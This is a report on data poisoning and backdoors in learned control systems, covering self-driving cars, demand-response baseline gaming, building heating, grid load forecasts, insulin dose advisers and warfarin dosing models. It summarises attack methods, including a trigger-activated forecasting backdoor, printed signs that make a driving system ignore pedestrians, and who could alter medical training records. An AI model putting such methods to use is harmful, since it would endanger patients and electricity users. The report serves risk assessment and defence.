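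Closed-course tests should catch a policy that drives poorly in general, and a frequency test should catch a resonant cruise controller. Finding an unknown visual trigger is much harder, since it could be almost any object in any position. Georgia Tech (2026) describes VillainNet, a backdoor in a type of network that contains many smaller ones, and reports that detecting it would take 66 times as much computing power and time.

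Emergency braking is probably the best defence against the cruise-control crashes. The impact speed was 19.5 km/h (5.4 m/s). Emergency brakes that slowed the victim 5 m/s² faster than the car ahead was slowing would need about 3 metres to remove a speed difference of that size. Burbano and colleagues tested no evasive system or anomaly detector, so their 100% crash rate applies to a car without these safeguards. The other driving experiments described here do not measure the effect of emergency braking either. Emergency braking can't be expected to stop a car from drifting into the next lane or braking for no reason, and it may fail to act if it relies on the same tampered perception network.

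### Whether the trigger would appear on a real road

An attacker has to choose between a common trigger, which is more likely to expose the fault, and a rare one, which someone usually has to put in front of the car. If ordinary traffic cones set off the fault, for example, cars will start misbehaving at roadworks and the manufacturer will investigate. The cruise-control trigger is also easy to notice. In the crash described above, the attacker's car had to change speed by at least 30 km/h every five or six seconds, and an attentive driver behind it would probably take over from the cruise control.

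An attacker at the roadside may not need to poison any data. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes experiments, also by Burbano and colleagues, in which signs with carefully chosen text made an autonomous driving system ignore pedestrians in 81.8% of cases. For an attack on one car, printing a sign is far easier than corrupting a dataset. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants the same weakness in every car that uses the model, or a trigger that looks harmless to everyone else.

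There is no publicly known case of a road accident caused by poisoned training data. Burbano and colleagues call their attack theoretical, but they have begun to share their findings with car makers and regulators, and they advise developers to audit their data sources. Investigators could miss a real case, because a car with a backdoor that makes it ignore a rider behaves much like a car trained on too few examples of riders. Investigators would need the training records as well as the crash data to tell the two apart.

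## Electricity demand response and building control

Power stations have to generate electricity at almost the moment people use it. If a grid operator expects a shortage, it can find more generation or ask customers to use less, which is called demand response. According to FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), participants in the seven US wholesale markets could provide 33,272 MW of demand response in 2024, about 6.5% of peak demand.

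### From a forecast to a payment

Demand response has four steps, and each relies on an estimate that someone makes from recorded data.

1. *Forecast.* The operator predicts the next day's demand from past demand, the calendar and the weather. Meters and weather services supply the data.
2. *Request or price signal.* If supply looks tight, the operator sends a request or a high price to large customers and to aggregators, companies that manage the devices of many small customers. An aggregator estimates how much its customers can cut from how they responded before.
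3. *Response.* Chargers pause, and buildings that have warmed up in advance let their heating idle. Their controllers may have learned from thermostat logs and from the occupants' requests.
4. *Payment.* The operator subtracts the customer's metered use from a baseline, which it estimates from the customer's own past use, and pays for the difference.

Smart meters supply much of this data. US utilities had 128.4 million of them at the end of 2023, about 77% of all meters. Where detailed meter data is not reasonably available, FERC has accepted estimates from a statistical sample of customers, Canary Media reports. PJM, the largest US grid operator, and its market monitor objected that this could undermine reliability, but FERC cited evidence that sampling can be at least as accurate as other methods. However, sampling gives each record more influence, so if 400 homes represent 40,000, one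 false record has the weight of 100 homes.

### Customers who inflate their baselines

Customers have a reason to inflate their baselines, because a higher baseline means a larger payment. The paper mill in Rumford did this in 2007, and a much larger case followed ten years later in the market run by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States.

Linde, an industrial gas company, has a plant in Indiana that can draw up to 330 MW. MISO calculated the plant's baseline from the previous 45 days, but normally left out days when it had accepted the plant's offer to reduce demand. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how Linde worked out that seven days of high use would set the baseline for the next 38. Linde then ran the plant at a lower level, as it had planned to do anyway, and collected payments for the difference. From 2020, it also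 ran some equipment only to raise its electricity use, and released the gases into the air.

The seven days made up only 16% of the 45-day window, but the baseline depended on them alone, so trimming unusual records would not have helped. If the plant used 300 MW on those days and 250 MW afterwards, MISO would have paid for a 50 MW reduction that had no real effect.

Linde agreed to repay $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, and the utility that handled its offers agreed to repay $7.7 million. Both accepted FERC's account of the facts without admitting or denying the violations. In October 2026 FERC approved tougher MISO penalties for customers who fail to deliver promised reductions (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves tougher MISO penalties for nonperforming demand-side resources*). Two commissioners wanted the effects monitored in case the rules drive out customers who perform well.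 Such penalties may do little about an inflated baseline, because the customer's meter readings appear to show the promised reduction.

Customers who steal electricity can also distort the models used to detect theft. The review *Data Poisoning* (2024) describes research in which altered meter data misled such software.

### The KTH Live-In Lab

The experiment closest to the control problem in this report concerns the heating of one apartment. In *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021) used a detailed simulation of one of the four test apartments at the KTH Live-In Lab in Stockholm, which are heated by ventilation air. They used it to tune an airflow controller from records and then to tamper with those records.

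They used virtual reference feedback tuning to set the three gains of a PID controller. The tuned controller was meant to warm an apartment from 15 to 21 °C in about an hour. To collect data, they simulated the apartment empty in winter, sent random airflow commands and logged the temperature every nine minutes.

Airflow must stay between 0% and 100%. In a careful version of the experiment, nearly all the random commands stayed within these limits. In a careless version, the commands varied so widely that about 62% would have hit a limit. The researchers ran each version 50 times with 100 records (15 hours) and 50 times with 1,000, then tested every controller for two simulated weeks with one person living in the apartment. The table shows the results without tampering, with error measured as the root-mean-square difference from 21 °C.

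| Experiment | Records | Average error | Controllers judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 0.13 °C | 100% |
| Careful | 1,000 | 0.12 °C | 100% |
| Careless | 100 | 0.70 °C | 84% |
| Careless | 1,000 | 0.08 °C | 100% |

The simulated attacker could read and change both the airflow and the temperature records, and knew how the engineers wanted the loop to behave. The researchers used Russo and Proutiere's two-level optimisation to search for harmful changes. In one example, they limited the total change to the airflow record to 10% of its overall size, and allowed a change twice as large in the temperature record. These percentages don't translate into degrees, because the changes were made to filtered data.

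Controllers from the careless experiment degraded most. Those from the careful experiment also became substantially worse with 1,000 records, but degraded less with 100. Russo and colleagues don't explain this, though one would expect a longer log to be harder to corrupt. They plotted the poisoned results as averages without tabulating them. They also named wasted energy as a possible aim of such an attack, but reported only how well the controllers held the temperature, so the study doesn't show how much the tampering would add to a heating bill.

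An unintentional mistake could be as bad as an attack. Six of the 50 controllers from the short, careless experiment had errors of about 5 °C without any tampering. An occupant would notice an error that large within a day, but a smaller one that wasted heat while keeping the rooms comfortable could go unnoticed all winter.

False readings can disturb the same building without any poisoning. *BIoTA Control-Aware Attack Analytics for Building Internet of Things* (2021) used a week of data from the Live-In Lab to calculate how false occupancy counts would affect its ventilation. In one scenario, the living room would receive 35% more air than it needed until the counts were correct again.

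### Learning what occupants want

Some building control systems also learn from occupants' requests. Researchers have let office workers vote on shared lighting and used the votes to estimate how much each person values comfort relative to a reward for saving energy. The control system can then use these estimates to predict how people will respond to a new incentive.

People don't always vote for what they want. *smartSDH* (2020) describes two office workers whose lights are set to the average of their votes. One votes for 100% brightness. The other wants 75%, so she votes for 50% to bring the average to 75%. If the building treats her vote as her preference, it will set the lights to 50% when her colleague is away, which is too dark for her.

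Like the insulin user who enters fake carbohydrates, she isn't trying to spoil what the system learns. Jia, Spanos and co-authors addressed deliberate poisoning of this kind of learning in a 2018 conference paper, which *A Deep Learning and Gamification Approach to Energy Conservation* (2018) cites. A wrong preference mostly causes discomfort, and the occupants can correct it if the building has a manual switch.

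*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* studied a program that learns to set prices in a microgrid, a small local network whose members both use and produce electricity. False data from a small fraction of the members' controllers slowed the program's learning, and larger changes to the data made it run at a loss. Members paid more, used their batteries less and had higher peaks in demand, the opposite of what the pricing was meant to achieve.

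### Load forecasts

Early attacks on load forecasts fed false data to models already in use. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen and Tan (2019) raised or lowered forecasts by falsifying only the temperatures that a model receives from online weather services. In a follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) found that false inputs could make the operator of a small simulated grid cut off customers' power. If an operator stores the same weather data to retrain the model, the false temperatures also poison the training data.

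Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System*, attacked the training of a linear regression model that kept updating as new records arrived. The attacker altered 5% to 20% of those records. They studied this attack in edge computing, where small processors near the equipment analyse data locally instead of sending it all to a central server.

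The model's mean squared error rose from 0.0035 to 0.018 when the attacker altered 5% of the records, and to 0.049 at 20%. The researchers had rescaled the data to run from 0 to 1, so the typical error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, grew from 6% of the range to 13% and then 22%.

Zhu and colleagues argue that this is dangerous because forecast errors normally have to stay within 5%. But a percentage of a plant's output range can be much smaller than the same percentage of its output. For a plant that varies between 400 and 500 MW, an error of 22% of the range is 22 MW, or about 5% of its output. The clean model would also have failed a limit of 5% of the range. The model used data from a single power plant and predicted that plant's output, not customer demand. The researchers did not simulate a grid, so the experiment provides better evidence about poisoning a regression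 than about blackouts.

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into a neural network that forecasts conditions on a distribution network, the local wires between a substation and its customers. When a trigger appeared in the recent readings, the neural network produced a false forecast designed to cause the most trouble for the software that used it. The researchers tested the effect on three kinds of decision, using four standard simulated distribution networks with 13 to 123 connection points. The table gives averages over the four networks.

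| Decision | Excess over best possible result, clean | With backdoor triggered | Voltage outside limits, clean | With backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 11% | 87% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Buying power and using batteries | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, plus car charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

In the second and third rows, the excess is mainly extra cost. In the first, it combines wasted power with penalties for bad voltage. Voltages outside the limits of 5% above or below normal became several times more common but stayed rare. Two anomaly-detection programs did no better than guessing at finding the poisoned data.

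On one simulated day, the triggered neural network predicted too much solar power, so the batteries didn't charge enough beforehand, the operator bought electricity at peak prices, and cars missed much of their evening charging. The simulation assumed that the operator could slow car charging at any moment. When the researchers removed that ability, the planning software could find no schedule that kept the power network within its limits. They describe this as a severe security failure, although they did not simulate what would physically happen next.

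An attacker who can place the trigger in the live readings could also try the simpler attacks from 2019, but a backdoor lets the attacker choose the false forecast in advance, including the hours when it does the most damage.

### A forecast 5% too low

Suppose an aggregator controls 200 MW of heating and car charging, and tampered records make the demand forecast 5% too low. The operator expects 190 MW of demand and is 10 MW short. If buying the missing power at short notice costs an extra $200 per megawatt-hour, a four-hour shortfall adds $8,000.

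The bias could come from a few large changes or many small ones. Halving a random 10% of the past readings lowers their average by 5%, and so does lowering every reading by 5%. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) considers the first kind of attack, which raises or lowers a random share of past loads, and proposes a regression that resists outliers. If every reading is 5% low, such a method has no outliers to reject, and neither does trimmed regression.

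The forecast would look accurate if the operator checked it against the same meters. A meter at the substation would reveal the problem, because it would show about 10 MW more than the customers' meters and normal losses combined.

The bias also changes the payments. If the buildings cut their use by 40 MW, to 160 MW, a baseline of 190 MW credits them with only 30 MW. Customers who tamper with the data would therefore push the baseline up instead. A baseline of 210 MW would credit them with 50 MW. This can also leave the operator short. If the operator correctly forecasts 200 MW but counts on a 50 MW reduction, it plans for 150 MW and is again 10 MW short.

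Ten megawatts is very little for a large grid. Advanced Energy United's *This Summer’s Weather Highlighted the Critical Role of Demand Response* reports that PJM's demand peaked at about 161,000 MW in June 2025, against a summer forecast of 154,000 MW. Without any tampering, that forecast was off by about 7,000 MW, or 700 times the ten megawatts. PJM had later forecasts to correct the seasonal one, but a 5% error in all the demand response registered with PJM in 2024 would still come to only about 430 MW.

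### When many loads err together

A wrong forecast for one building makes its rooms cold or its bill higher. An attacker could endanger the grid only by making many loads go wrong in the same direction at the same time, which is easier if they share a controller. The 200 MW in the example could be 100,000 heat pumps of 2 kW each. They normally switch on and off at different times, so perhaps half are running at once. If a poisoned controller switched them all on in the same minute, demand would jump by 100 MW, ten times the forecasting error.

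Grid operators keep reserves for sudden changes of this kind, mainly because power stations fail. In June 2025, New England's operator unexpectedly lost generation during a heat wave. According to FERC, the resulting alert allowed it to use its reserves, lower the voltage slightly, import emergency power and, if necessary, ask the public to use less electricity. These measures work whether the shortage comes from a broken turbine or a poisoned forecast. Operators can also see total demand as it changes, so they can respond before anyone finds the false records.

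Reserves are least dependable when an attacker would most like to strike, because the operator may already be using them. On those days, demand response is part of the safety margin. When a substation serving Baltimore failed in August 2025, demand response reduced the load by 230 MW. Together with lower voltage, this limited the loss of supply to 20 MW for 28 minutes. Without these measures, PJM might have had to cut off 1,200 MW. Tampering that stopped 200 MW of heat pumps from responding would have mattered a great deal that day, though it would have had little visible effect in an ordinary week.

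Some grid protection doesn't depend on forecasts. Grid frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and an under-frequency relay disconnects a load when the frequency drops below a set point. A poisoned forecast cannot change the relay's measurement. Texas counts some loads with these relays among its reserves.

Relays and fuses also protect each feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood. If the 100,000 heat pumps were spread over 40 feeders, the forecasting error would add only 0.25 MW to each, but the simultaneous restart would add 2.5 MW. The restart could trip the protection on a feeder already near its limit. The cables would be undamaged, but everyone on the feeder would lose power, including people who depend on electric heating or medical equipment at home.

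Operators then have to restore supply in stages, using load forecasts to decide how much they can reconnect at once. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines how false inputs to a forecast can affect this process. Its attacker acts at run time, but a model trained on low readings would also lead the operator to reconnect too many homes, which might trip the feeder again.

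## Who could alter a medical device's training data, and whether they would

Few medical devices both learn from data and act on the body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of authorised devices that use artificial intelligence, though it does not present the list as complete. Most of the listed devices read images. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 1,094, cardiovascular medicine for 136, neurology for 65 and anaesthesiology for 26. By September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

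Poisoned training data could make software that reads medical images miss a tumour. This could kill the patient, but a doctor normally looks at the same image before treatment starts. An insulin pump acts every few minutes without anyone's approval. Tampering is therefore most worrying in devices that dose, stimulate or ventilate, and in apps that tell patients how much insulin to inject.

### Which devices learn

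*GlucOS* (2024), a paper on a secure design for insulin systems, reported that no automated insulin system then used a deep neural network, though some used simpler statistical methods such as linear regression. Developers avoided deep networks because people cannot easily inspect how such a network reaches a prediction, and one bad prediction could lead to a lethal dose.

This still seems true of the products on sale. Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, list four systems that use model predictive control (CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ), one that uses PID control (MiniMed 780G) and one that uses fuzzy logic, a set of rules with gradual boundaries instead of sharp thresholds. The iLet has its own adaptive algorithm. Their literature search ended in June 2026, before MiniMed (2026) announced FDA clearance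 of the MiniMed Fit pump in November.

Neural-network controllers have reached patients in trials. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials of insulin dosing with some form of artificial intelligence. In one, six adults spent a week using AIDANET, a neural network that fits in 11 kilobytes. It closely reproduces an older algorithm's doses, with 99% of the small automatic ones differing by less than 0.032 units. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot trial in which a neural network used a sixth of the computation of model predictive control and kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for model predictive control.

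Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to adopt such networks, since pumps have small processors and batteries. A network that copies an existing algorithm may also be harder to poison through patient records, because its training examples include the doses that the existing algorithm would give. If an attacker altered a patient's glucose history, the algorithm would still give a sensible dose for the altered history, so the attacker would need to alter the doses as well.

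Dose advisers, which are apps that recommend an insulin dose for the patient to inject, probably depend more on training data. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) studied 15 authorised devices that use machine learning. Five were for diabetes, including d-Nav, which predicts insulin doses, and DreaMed Advisor Pro. Manufacturers disclose so little that the researchers had to guess the learning method of all five. For One Drop, a glucose-monitoring product, they guessed a long short-term memory network, whereas Niu and Lam describe a multi-layer perceptron, a simpler kind of neural network.

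In September 2026 the FDA cleared another DreaMed product, MODI. *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI* (Pennic, 2026) describes it as the first mobile app to send autonomous dose adjustments directly to people who inject insulin for type 2 diabetes. An app can do this with fixed rules, so the clearance alone does not show that patient records shaped MODI's advice.

A person who reads the advice can reject it, but may not do so often. In a hospital trial described by Rodrigues and colleagues, doctors adopted 98.9% of a learned system's dose recommendations. The recommendations were good. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in range, compared with 73.6% when senior endocrinologists chose the doses, so the trial doesn't show that doctors would accept bad advice. But someone who has agreed with a system many times may not question a dose that is slightly too high.

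It is less clear how many other devices contain learned controllers. An adaptive neurostimulator adjusts its electrical pulses to the brain activity it records, and some ventilators and anaesthesia machines adjust air or drugs in response to measurements. These devices run closed loops, but they need not learn from stored records, because a clinician can set the thresholds. The FDA's categories don't show which devices have learned controllers. For example, the two neurological devices in the table by Mitra and colleagues assess brain injuries and monitor patients during surgery, and neither delivers stimulation.

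If learned neurostimulators do become common, their security may be poor at first. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) found that security research on brain-computer interfaces lags well behind the devices. They list supply chains, cloud servers and machine-learning models among the parts an attacker could target.

### From a glucose reading to a released model

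Suppose a company sells an insulin dose adviser and retrains its model once a year on its users' records. At three in the morning, a user's glucose is 62 mg/dL. If the training set records this reading as 110, the model learns that the previous evening's dose was about right, when it was too large.

A reading passes through several systems before it reaches the model. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route for this kind of device, in which a sensor sends the reading to a phone and the phone sends it to a model in the cloud. The model's recommended dose then goes back to the phone, which displays it or passes it to a pump. If the model is retrained, the reading is also stored, added to a training set and used to produce a new release.

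| Stage | Who could change the reading | Whose records they could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The wearer, the sensor's manufacturer, someone within radio range | One person's, or every wearer's through the sensor's software |
| Phone | The user, malware, an app supplier | One person's, or many people's through a popular app |
| Cloud storage | Clinic staff, company employees, the hosting company, an intruder | A clinic's patients, or all users |
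| Training set | Data engineers, contractors, contributors to shared datasets | All records, or only a contributor's own |
| Training and release | Developers, suppliers of training software | All records, and also the model itself |

Someone could alter the data at the sensor, which the app's developer usually doesn't make. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) notes that DreaMed Advisor Pro works with nine models of continuous glucose sensor and with every approved ordinary glucose meter. Some commercial meters have had software flaws that would let someone change their readings. An attacker could also interfere with the radio link between the sensor and the phone. Bagley and colleagues add that someone could replace a device's built-in software during manufacture, shipping or a routine update.

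Hallajiyan and colleagues contrast this with cars and industrial equipment, where they say one manufacturer usually designs both the device and its cloud software. This slightly overstates the difference, since driving datasets also pass through outside suppliers. But unlike a car owner, who doesn't choose the car's cameras, a patient may choose the sensor, phone and pump separately. The twiist insulin system, for example, combines a pump from DEKA, an algorithm from Tidepool and a FreeStyle Libre sensor.

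Users enter their meals (sometimes fake ones) and in some cases their doses on the phone. Niu and Lam describe patients who modify their devices. Nightscout, an open-source project, began as a way to get glucose readings out of a commercial sensor and watch them remotely. These users want better treatment, but a manufacturer that accepts data from modified devices can be less sure where the data came from.

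Encryption protects much of the route up to this point. Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 check the identity of connected devices and encrypt their messages, according to Niu and Lam, while the maker of the MiniMed 780G discloses no details. These protections don't stop someone with a legitimate account at the other end, such as a clinic employee with permission to correct patient records, from falsifying the data.

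A data engineer prepares the training set by collecting the stored records, converting units, removing duplicates and discarding readings that look wrong. Large changes are easiest to make at this stage. They may also be hardest to recognise here, because engineers have good reason to remove false night-time lows caused by pressure on the sensor and could remove real ones too, by mistake or on purpose. A second person could catch this by comparing the discarded readings with the patients' other records, but only if the company saves the discarded readings.

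The number of records limits how much of the training data a single user can alter. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, or about 105,000 a year. If 1,000 users each supply a year of data, changing 1% of the readings means changing more than a million, the amount ten users supply. An intruder who can write to the company's database could do this in one operation, but a single dishonest user could not. A user's share of the data is larger within a small group. If only 20 of the 1,000 users are pregnant, two of them supply a tenth of the data on glucose in pregnancy.

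Shared datasets are much smaller. Niu and Lam list several that researchers use for glucose prediction and security experiments. OhioT1DM covers 12 people for eight weeks, so each person supplies about 8% of the data. REPLACE-BG covers 226 adults for 26 weeks. Researchers collected both in organised studies, so a stranger could not simply add records. The OpenHumans collection is more open because members of a diabetes community donate their own glucose, insulin and activity records.

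A person who hosts a copy of a dataset could also alter it before others download it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the poisoning of very large public datasets as increasingly practical, partly because different servers hold different pieces. That evidence concerns data from across the web. A glucose dataset from one university is easier to protect because the university can publish a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and developers can compare it with the checksum of their copy.

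Checking that records belong to the right person is harder. Niu and Lam describe a classifier that judged whether 15 days of glucose readings came from a particular person. It was right 86.8% of the time among the REPLACE-BG participants. They suggest that such a classifier could help detect compromised data, but because it is wrong about one time in eight, it could at most help engineers decide which records to check first.

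During training, the false reading of 110 slightly changes some of the model's parameters, as do millions of other readings. The model doesn't keep the reading as a separate item, so someone who inspected only the released model would have no direct way to find it.

### Attacks on insulin systems so far

Niu and Lam carried out the most thorough review of insulin-system security. They searched five databases for work published between 2010 and February 2025, found 53 relevant papers, and added 23 by following citations. From these 76 papers and from manufacturers' notices, they listed 16 attacks. The table groups the attacks by their main target, although some could fit more than one group.

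| What the attacker changed | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Commands to the pump, or the radio link that carries them | 7 |
| Sensor readings or other inputs | 6 |
| The controller's program or logic | 2 |
| Availability, by jamming communication | 1 |
| Training data | 0 |

Niu and Lam say that attackers could influence a model during training, but the two studies they cite for attacks on learned models changed the inputs to trained models. In one, changing glucose readings by only about 1 mg/dL led a reinforcement-learning controller to seriously harm simulated patients over time. The attacker needed to know or estimate the model's parameters, which Niu and Lam rate as a high level of capability.

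The absence of training-data attacks from the list is better evidence of what security researchers have studied than of what is possible. The search terms included phrases such as "artificial pancreas" and "automated insulin delivery". A paper about poisoning a glucose predictor could have contained none of them, and then only the citation search would have found it. Researchers also had little reason to poison the training data of pumps that learn only a few settings.

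Niu and Lam label two of the 16 attacks as real-world cases, but neither is an attack on a patient. One is a 2018 warning from Medtronic that someone nearby could copy a remote control's radio signal and make certain pumps deliver unwanted insulin. The other is a recall, dated 2023 in their table, of equipment that someone nearby might have been able to control wirelessly. Of the other 14, researchers tested 11 in experiments and worked out three in theory.

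### Tools for finding weak points

Manufacturers are supposed to look for such weaknesses before a device goes on sale. Mitra and colleagues read the public summaries that companies submitted to the FDA for devices with machine learning. In the summaries for more than 65% of the devices, the manufacturer either did not say how it had assessed security or described a method the researchers considered inadequate. No summary before 2014 mentioned a security assessment, but mentions have become more common since. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, so these figures are better evidence of how transparent they are than of how secure their devices are.

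The same researchers have built tools to make the assessments easier, using a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security. An analyst draws the device, its users and its connected equipment as a set of control loops, lists the losses to prevent, and works out when each command would be unsafe. For an insulin system, one loss is severe low glucose, and an unsafe command is a large dose when glucose is already falling. The analyst then looks for ways an attacker could cause that command.

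The last step takes security expertise that many medical developers lack. Hallajiyan and colleagues built a program called SAMD to automate much of it:

1. SAMD searches a device's documents for the technologies it uses, such as Bluetooth or a particular operating system.
2. It looks up the ten most recent known vulnerabilities for each technology in a public database, and a language model discards those that could not lead to false data.
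3. A language model then writes scenarios in which an attacker uses the remaining vulnerabilities to feed false data to the device's model.

The researchers tested SAMD on five authorised devices, including d-Nav and a camera system that monitors vital signs. Every technology it identified was correct, but more than a third of the vulnerabilities it returned were wrong for the device (precision was 63.2%). The attack scenarios scored 95.3% for accuracy, but a language model did the grading, and a plausible scenario may not work on real equipment.

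SAMD covers only false data that reaches a model in use. Its map of a device would still be a good starting point for studying training data, because a false reading that reaches the model today can also enter a later training set. An analyst would need to add to it the stored records, the scripts that clean them, any outside datasets and the people who approve a release. The vulnerability database would help only a little with these additions, since a data engineer with permission to edit the records doesn't need a software flaw to tamper with them.

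### The dispute over likelihood

Medical devices have many known security flaws. Mitra and colleagues cite a study that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products from 117 companies, 160 of them with publicly available methods of attack. They also cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. Most of these flaws have nothing to do with training data, but a flaw that lets someone change a measurement could matter if a manufacturer later trains a model on that measurement.

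Hospitals may be more exposed to training-data tampering than home users. In a study of 20 authorised devices, Elnawawy and colleagues found that most of those open to attack during training were in hospitals or diagnostic centres, where many patients share the same sensors. Someone who controlled a shared sensor for long enough could corrupt many patients' records without breaking into the manufacturer's systems.

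The other reason for concern is that an attacker who poisons a model can affect everyone who receives the next release, whereas one who takes over a pump by radio has to be nearby and endangers one person. If 50,000 people use a dose adviser and the altered data make it recommend dangerous doses to one in 1,000 of them, 50 people are at risk. They may live in different countries and have different doctors, each of whom would probably see an isolated case of low glucose.

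Sceptics can reply that easier attacks are available at almost every step. Researchers took control of early insulin equipment from at least 20 metres away with ordinary radio hardware, and an engineer showed at a 2012 security conference that someone could deliver a fatal dose from 300 feet (about 90 metres). Elnawawy and colleagues consider it easier to attack a working model than its training, because the attacker needs fewer false inputs. An attack on a working model also takes effect immediately. Someone who poisons a training set may wait months for the next release, can't be sure the altered records will survive cleaning, and may never learn whether the attack worked.

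The attacker also needs access to the training data, which companies keep private. Outsiders often don't know what kind of model they would be attacking, either. This secrecy is an obstacle, but a weaker one than it appears. Digge and colleagues showed that some attacks on linear controllers work whatever method the engineers use. Employees also already know both the model and the data.

It is also hard to see who would benefit from poisoning the data. A person who wants to hurt a particular patient has little use for an attack that affects strangers. A criminal who has broken into a medical company can make money more directly by encrypting its files and demanding a ransom. Bagley and colleagues cite more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks worldwide in the first nine months of 2025, nearly 50% more than a year earlier. Poisoning would make more sense for someone who wanted to discredit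 a company or cause widespread harm unnoticed, such as a hostile government or a resentful employee. An extortionist might also claim to have altered the records, which could be costly for the company even if the claim were false.

The sceptics' comparison with pump takeovers is strongest for older equipment. Newer products encrypt their radio links and check which devices are connected, which makes a takeover harder but does not protect the training data. If manufacturers keep improving the links while their models come to depend more on users' data, poisoning will become more attractive by comparison. Even then, an intruder who can edit a company's training records might also be able to alter the finished model directly, unless the company guards its releases more closely than its data. Many companies probably do, since more people need to work with the data than need to approve a release.

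An attacker seems unlikely to tamper with training data to hurt a particular person who wears one of today's pumps. The more plausible danger is that an insider, supplier or intruder who is willing to wait will target a dose adviser that retrains on its users' records, or a hospital device that learns from shared sensors. Nobody has enough evidence to estimate either risk usefully.

### Why the absence of reports is weak evidence

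Niu and Lam's list contains no confirmed case of someone altering an insulin system's training data. This is limited reassurance, because there are several reasons to doubt that investigators would recognise such a case.

Low and high glucose are common in people who use insulin, and a bad dose can follow a miscounted meal, exercise, illness or a blocked tube. Equipment also fails without any attack. Niu and Lam cite 24 device failures and recalls at one manufacturer of insulin systems by 2023. Mitra and colleagues cite a study of problems with machine-learning devices in which more than 80% of the reports to the FDA involved missing or wrong data. An investigator who found a false reading would have good reason to suspect the sensor first.

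Few people are in a position to notice a pattern. Many manuals make patients responsible for monitoring their own devices, which Niu and Lam call unrealistic, especially during sleep. Lunde (2026) examined 1,357 devices that use artificial intelligence and found that only three had been evaluated for patient outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. If a new release made patients slightly worse off, researchers would often have no earlier measurement to compare it with.

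Under these conditions, the lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone puts the chance that an attack of this kind has already happened at 5%, and thinks investigators would recognise and report one such attack in ten. The lack of reports should lower that estimate only to about 4.5%. If investigators would report nine in ten, it should fall to about 0.5%. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against pump takeovers, which may leave an unexplained dose in the pump's log, than against poisoned data.

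The lack of reported attacks isn't evidence that one has happened, either. There may be no reports because nobody has tried, and until recently few devices learned enough from patient data to make an attack worth the effort. For the same reason, the lack of reported attacks on older pumps is weak evidence that neural-network controllers are safe. Manufacturers could make a future lack of reports more informative by keeping a signed copy of every training set, along with the records they discarded. Investigators could then compare the readings used to train a suspect model with those still stored on patients' devices.

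## Experiments with tampered medical training data

Researchers have tampered with medical training data in experiments for more than a decade. Most of the models they attacked either predict something about a patient or recommend a dose, and a person decides what to do with the result. The experiments help show how much tampering a medical model can tolerate.

### Medical classifiers and warfarin doses

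Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, attacked six machine-learning algorithms on five healthcare datasets. An attacker could succeed with only summary statistics of the training set, and in some cases without access to it, though the attacks then did less damage. As a defence, they proposed tracking several measures of accuracy and looking for unexpected changes. This should catch an attack that makes a model worse for everyone, but probably not a targeted one.

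Unlike a classifier, which picks from a list of answers such as "disease" or "no disease", a dosing model produces a number, which an attacker can shift by a little or a lot. The best-studied medical example is warfarin, a blood thinner. Too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots, and the right dose varies widely between patients. Researchers have trained models to estimate the right dose from a patient's demographic details, genes and other medicines.

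Jagielski and colleagues, who developed the TRIM defence, trained several kinds of linear regression on 1,400 records from a public warfarin dataset of 5,700 patients. Their attacker knew the training data and the learning method, and added false records, using a program to choose the patient details and doses that would do the most damage. When false records made up 20% of the training set, one model's recommended dose changed by at least 93% for three quarters of patients and by at least 139% for half of all patients. At 8%, half the doses still changed by at least 75%.

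The median dose in the data was 30 mg a week, so a 139% increase would raise it to about 72 mg. A doctor or pharmacist would probably question many changes of that size. The attack also worked when the attacker had only a similar dataset instead of the real one. On the warfarin data, this version raised the error more than the original did, by 9% for one model and 30% for another.

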